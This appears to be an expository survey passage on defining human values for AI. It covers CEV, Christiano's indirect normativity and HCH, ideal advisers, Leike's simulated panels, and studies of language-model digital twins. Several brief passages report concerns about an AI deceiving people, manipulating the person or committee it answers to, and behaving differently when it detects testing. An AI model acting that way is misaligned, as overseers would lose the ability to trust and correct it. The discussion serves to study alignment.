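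Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that people have barely begun. Two people who set off five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles. Even if superintelligent advisers corrected everyone's factual errors, people might still have different starting values and different ideas of how to reflect.

Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. CEV would preserve some of this pressure, because it is based on what people would want if they had grown up together. Growing up together could bring their volitions closer, but it would be hard to tell whether people had learned from one another or the more forceful had pressured the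 rest into agreeing.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, object to the assumption that rational people would eventually agree under ideal conditions. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They argue that in practice deep disagreements often survive more education, information and time to think. Cultures differ, for example, over whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together without shared values, and that AI developers should ask how people can live together.

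*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly denies that human ethics rests on a core that everyone shares. It describes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share a single coherent extrapolated volition. If this is the story of the al-Qaeda programmers, the paper's description overstates their agreement, because the two sides accept the same procedure but expect different results. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that helps people flourish, also does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

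These objections are stronger against the hope that CEV would tell an AI what to do in general than against CEV as Yudkowsky defined it. He allowed that humanity might not want anything in this sense, in which case the system should stop. Evidence from people today also can't show what they would want if they knew vastly more. But if people's extrapolated volitions agree on only a few things, such as preventing human extinction, a properly cautious AI would do those things and leave the rest to living people. They would then have to settle their disagreements in the usual ways, including over who should be in charge.

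Agreement could also be dangerous. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, points out that idealised humans might approve of well-meant deception, and an AI following CEV would then deceive us. The paper proposes that AI meet standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no volition could override. Developers can already check a system's accuracy and competence, but nobody can check an extrapolated volition. However, whoever sets these standards makes the kind of permanent choice that Yudkowsky refused to make when he left a list of rights out of CEV.

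People may benefit from more thought even if they still disagree. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, learning more about one's own values can widen the range of possible deals between people and raise what each can expect to get. For example, two people might split an orange, until they realise that one wants the juice and the other wants the peel. Both can then have everything they wanted, though their values are no closer than before. The proof assumes that reflection takes almost no resources, which may be reasonable for a superintelligence. But someone would still have to decide what happens if people reach no deal, and a bad choice would restore the leverage of those who threaten to block one.

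## Extrapolating a chosen person or a simulated panel

A developer could extrapolate the volition of one carefully chosen person, or predict what a small panel would decide, to avoid having to reconcile billions of people's volitions through bargaining. Someone would still have to choose the person or the panel. That choice would matter less if very different people reached similar conclusions given enough knowledge and time.

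### One person with unlimited time

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing a way to find out what is good, instead of describing the good itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what he believed was the first precise version that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer picks a person and collects enough data about her brain to define a mathematical model that behaves as she does.
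2. The definition places this model in an imaginary world with an extremely powerful computer. She can study, run experiments, simulate colleagues and take as long as she likes.
3. She eventually settles on a utility function, a rule that scores every possible future. The AI then tries to bring about a future with a high score.

The AI would have to estimate the result of the simulation, but nobody has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is exact but hard to compute. The AI might not know what the chosen person would think about animals after a thousand years of study, but it could be fairly sure that she wouldn't want everyone dead.

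The scheme lets people building AI in a hurry leave the hard philosophy to someone with plenty of time. But Christiano didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and said nobody should want to run an AI on these values. One commenter worried that the AI might influence the person it was supposed to obey. If she tries to work out what the AI is doing, it could behave in ways that lead her to choose an easily satisfied utility function. This can't happen if her reasoning ignores what the AI does.

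The scheme also gives one person more power than any leader in Bendahan's experiments had, because her conclusion binds everybody and nobody can outvote her. The unlimited time that would make a kind person better informed would also give a cruel person longer to plan.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's later idea spreads the thinking over many copies of a person. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) calls it HCH, an acronym that contains itself. It was his best attempt to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

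Hugh must answer a question and can ask a machine questions of his own. The machine replies exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so he is in effect consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies. The output is the first Hugh's answer.

Suppose Hugh wants to choose where to live from 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and cares about 20 features, such as safety and price. A separate copy of him can spend half an hour on each feature of each neighbourhood, while other copies combine the results. The 120,000 tasks would take one person about 30 working years, but no copy works for long. Iterated amplification, in which a model learns to answer as a person with helpers would, is a way to approximate this.

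HCH therefore resembles a very large organisation in which each person works for no more than an afternoon, rather than one person thinking for a very long time. It works only if the question can be broken into pieces small enough to finish in that time. Choosing a neighbourhood can probably be divided this way, but working out a new moral theory may not be, because the insight might come only to someone who has held the whole problem in mind for years.

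Copies of Hugh can catch his random mistakes, such as a misread figure, by checking one another's work. But if Hugh believes that people exaggerate the danger of floods, so do the copies who study the river and compare neighbourhoods, and so does the Hugh who makes the final choice. If the Hugh at each level passes on only 90 percent of the risk reported to him, the reported risk falls to about 35 percent of the original after ten levels.

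The copies would also share Hugh's character. If he secretly wants power, the copies checking each other's work do too. An argument that would fool or corrupt one copy would also work on the rest. A developer could put different people at different levels, so that someone without Hugh's blind spots checks the flood risk, but then she would have to choose a committee.

Christiano hoped that practical versions of HCH would follow the person's enlightened judgement "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". He also thought that if Hugh, the human in HCH, refused to consider strange arguments, the system would be more likely to stay faithful to his interests but would solve fewer problems.

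A commenter on the post noticed that several different sets of answers may fit the definition of HCH, some of them weird. If Hugh always passed his question to the machine unchanged and repeated its reply, any answer would fit. Limiting the number of levels solves this, because the copies at the bottom then have to answer unaided.

### Objections to ideal advisers

Philosophers have long used idealised people to explain what is good for someone. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed, clear-thinking Ana would want the actual Ana to want. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommended such theories as a promising approach for AI.

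David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives open to Ana, the adviser has to know from experience what each is like. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived as a banker and a rock star can't experience an Amish life the way a person who has never known anything else does.

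The adviser could live the lives one after another, but her verdict might then depend on their order. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that she could then compare the lives fairly, or even stay sane. She might also have become so superior to Ana that she sees Ana's life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and concludes that Ana would be better off dead.

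Defenders can give the adviser a mind large enough to hold many lives at once. They can also let several versions of Ana report on one life each and then vote or bargain, although the voting rule may then decide the outcome. To stop the adviser from looking down on Ana, they can ask what the adviser would want if she were about to take Ana's place. None of these changes fully answers the philosopher Connie Rosati's 1995 argument that so much information could change Ana's personality, which would make it unclear why Ana should accept the adviser's wishes as her own.

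An AI developer, unlike these philosophers, doesn't need the adviser to define what is good for Ana. Her advice only has to be better than the available alternatives and avoid disaster. But Railton's adviser advises only herself, while the utility function in Christiano's scheme applies to everyone, so the developer also needs to know whether another adviser would have chosen a similar one.

That depends on why people disagree. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* explains how someone called Bob could be wrong about what his own values imply. He may oppose abortion because he mistakenly believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world, or because he is confused about consciousness. If his neighbour disagrees with him only for such reasons, they would agree if they knew enough, and it wouldn't matter which of them the developer picked.

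But if they care about different things, knowledge may only make each of them better at pursuing their own aims. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that fully rational people would converge on what to do in the same circumstances, though Sobel and others have disputed this. Allan Gibbard, who proved the theorem about drawing ballots, imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to make others suffer. This Caligula has made no factual mistake, and with more information he would only find new ways to hurt people.

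A developer who plans to idealise someone can worry less about what that person knows now, because the procedure adds knowledge. It doesn't reliably make the person kinder or fairer, so those traits matter more here than when choosing an ordinary rater. For example, a humble nurse might be a better starting point than a brilliant but callous professor.

### Reasoning far from experience

Even a kind person may reason badly in situations unlike any she has known. Wei Dai, who questioned how Irving modelled human error, worried that debate and similar schemes could push real or simulated people into such situations, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. A judge might face a kind of question no human has considered, or an argument that affects her the way a jailbreak affects a chatbot.

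People can sometimes use philosophy to deal with unfamiliar questions, but Wei Dai thinks this is slow and depends heavily on the path a person takes. People readily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. For example, Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and even analytic philosophers confidently disagree with one another and rarely change their minds. Wei Dai hopes that humanity can still make progress if left to itself, but doubts that it would under much pressure from a system trained to win arguments.

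Irving broadly agreed with the concern but was more optimistic about getting by with imperfect formal theories. Newtonian physics, for example, is wrong at very high speeds but still works in a wide range of cases. Wei Dai objected that we can see our formal theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they hold. An AI that always relied on Newtonian physics could do very badly, especially against an adversary.

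Irving answered that physicists noticed the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had a replacement. People might similarly recognise when a question is beyond what their moral and philosophical ideas can handle. An AI system could then report that it is uncertain. This would make it less useful, which is acceptable only if nobody needs perfect answers to compete with other AI systems.

Wei Dai's concern is most serious for Christiano's 2012 scheme, because nobody has ever spent thousands of years alone with an almost unlimited computer. The person might become wise, go mad, or adopt a bizarre philosophy early on and spend the rest of her time elaborating it. Predicting what ordinary people would say after a few days of discussion requires much less extrapolation from what we know about them.

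### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Jan Leike (2023), who then led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested doing this with language models. *A proposal for importing society's values*, his post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, concerns decisions that affect everyone, such as how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. Technology companies mostly make these decisions alone, and Leike feared that commercial pressure would otherwise determine them.

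The developer would first collect questions that depend on values, such as grey areas in a content policy. People from varied backgrounds would then discuss them, using AI assistants to find facts and suggest compromises. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. The developer would train a language model on these records to imitate each participant, given that person's background. To answer a new question, copies of the model, each given a different background, would discuss it, and the developer would combine their conclusions.

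Leike wanted to simulate panels because a real one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while training a chatbot raises millions of small questions. At the time, a cheap OpenAI model cost about 1/200 as much as a fast typist on the US minimum wage. A chatbot might even have a button for objecting to an answer, which would start a simulated panel whose discussion the user could read or join. Real people would still make the important decisions.

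The rule for combining opinions could determine many of the results. Minorities with strong feelings tend to have little influence in an ordinary vote. Leike also considered quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes uses *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast one vote on each of 100 questions, or ten votes on the question they care about most. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but a developer can prevent simulated ones from doing so.

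Leike described the proposal as a concrete step towards CEV, but it would represent people's present values. When those values change, the developer would have to record new discussions, so moral progress would be no faster than it is among humans. Making the simulated people smarter might speed it up, but education also tends to change people's values, and Leike left open how to separate gains in intelligence from changes in values.

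The people in the recordings would have far more influence than anyone else, so the developer would still have to choose them carefully. The drawbacks Leike listed also include stereotypes, the difficulty of simulating people who change their minds, and having no one to hold responsible.

### How well models imitate people

Early results were promising. One study interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built a "digital twin" of each, a language model meant to answer as that person would. On a large social survey, the twins matched people's answers 85 percent as often as people reproduced their own earlier answers. A second study, with over 2,000 people, reported 88 percent.

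In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins from the second study a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants and compared each person's answers with their twin's. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' answers measures whether the twins capture differences between people.

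| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with a person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Leike had rejected demographic facts as a basis for simulation because people in the same group hold very different views, which is true. But adding hundreds of personal answers didn't make the twins significantly more accurate, and the correlation clearly rose but stayed low. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also concludes that richer descriptions fail to make models faithful to individuals.

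A model can seem accurate by predicting something close to the average for everyone, since most people are near it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore tested whether personality predictions also held for people with unusually high or low scores. The models' predictions often stayed near the population average or their own default. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits. A panel of these digital twins would leave out many of the unusual people a lottery sometimes selects.

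The twins' errors about individuals don't fully cancel out, so they matter even to a developer who only wants a group's verdict. The twins' average answer differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of 164 outcomes. The average of 40 randomly chosen people would typically be off by only about 0.16 standard deviations. Adding more people would reduce this error further, but adding more twins wouldn't help much because their errors tend to be in the same direction. Besides varying too little and relying on stereotypes, the twins were too rational, had ideological biases and represented some groups better than others.

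Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. Asked whether to help parents through flexible work or higher parental-leave pay, every simulated person chose flexible work, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. Within demographic groups, simulated and real answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

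The researchers then seated agents in groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. The agents replied to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and 35 to 50 percent of them switched sides. But in five of the six models tested, the groups reached almost the same result when each agent saw only its own statements. A reader of the debate transcripts would probably have thought that the agents were persuading one another, which is a problem for Leike's hope that people could check a simulated panel by reading its discussion.

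Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real panel that considered in 2017 whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from survey records of real people, matched to the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Simulations with six models |
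|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After receiving information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After deliberation | 59% | 31–49% |

All six simulated panels ended up favouring the opposite of what the real panel recommended. They also came to agree with one another more, so a developer who treated agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Changing the name of the plant didn't make the simulations noticeably more accurate, so the models' knowledge of the real outcome doesn't explain the mismatch.

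In another test, agents received the same counter-argument, but its stated source varied. Between 81 and 93 percent switched sides when it was presented as their own earlier statement. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. Real people can be stubborn too, but agents that discount an argument because it came from someone else are a poor imitation of people learning from each other.

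Leike's full proposal might do better than Jang's agents, which knew only five facts about each respondent and hadn't been trained on recordings of real deliberations. The agents also read only short summaries, while the real panel had presentations, study materials and a three-day session with experts. But training on deliberations might not be enough. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem whether language models can represent how a citizens' assembly might change people's values, because the models learn from the texts of particular present-day cultures.

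Jang and colleagues suggest using simulations to find arguments instead. The organisers of a real panel could run a simulation beforehand to look for objections their speakers had forgotten. A poor estimate of how many people hold a view does less harm in this case, because the panel members can judge the arguments themselves.

### Predicting the committee

Better models may eventually predict a panel's verdicts accurately, and the panel may then no longer need to meet. Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, who study how humans and AI can check AI systems together, argued online that people will need to keep confirming that AI follows human values. A commenter objected that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI can predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the commenter argued, the committee doesn't need to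 meet. The commenter added that real committee members are easier to manipulate than a prediction inside the AI's decision-making.

The commenter also doubted that a better committee was the right goal. People's answers depend on how a question is framed and what they have recently read, so no committee simply reports what humans value. An AI should instead learn an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency.

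Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned such an account, or that its predictions were right. People would have to evaluate the predictions. If these proved accurate, people could evaluate less, but would still need to check occasionally because values change and AI systems can drift. An AI might also recognise when people are testing it and behave differently afterwards.

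The commenter is right that an accurate prediction makes a meeting redundant as a source of information, but only real people can establish that the prediction is accurate. Comparing predictions with real verdicts on 300 questions would take about nine panels if each settled 35 questions, as the one in Snohomish did. At $300,000 each, the panels would cost $2.7 million, which a large AI company could afford. But even if the predictions matched all 300 verdicts, the same doubt would remain as with a human judge who had a perfect score, and an error rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

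Real panels also disagree with one another. If the public is split 55 to 45 and two panels of 41 people each vote without deliberating, they will reach opposite verdicts nearly two times in five. The developer would therefore have to put some questions to several real panels to learn how much they normally disagree before attributing a mismatch to the prediction.

Someone also has to choose the people for these tests. A model could perfectly predict the answers of raters screened for agreement with a company's staff and still be wrong about the public. If the developer tests it on cardiologists, it may accurately predict how cautious they are but not how cautious patients are. Leike points out that checks work only for backgrounds shared by real people who can take part. If a simulation includes a combination of traits that nobody has, there is nobody to compare it with.

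Even accurate simulations wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, because fair and open procedures have value beyond the results they produce. A defendant could reasonably object to a simulated jury even if its verdicts always matched a real jury's. Leike accepts that legitimacy is a major weakness of simulated panels, since most people don't take part and few understand the technology.

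The more a scheme idealises people, the harder it is to test. A developer can check a prediction of what 40 people would decide after three weekends against what 40 people actually decide, but nobody can check a prediction of what someone would decide after thinking for a thousand years. People would have to accept or reject that prediction using the knowledge and values they have now.
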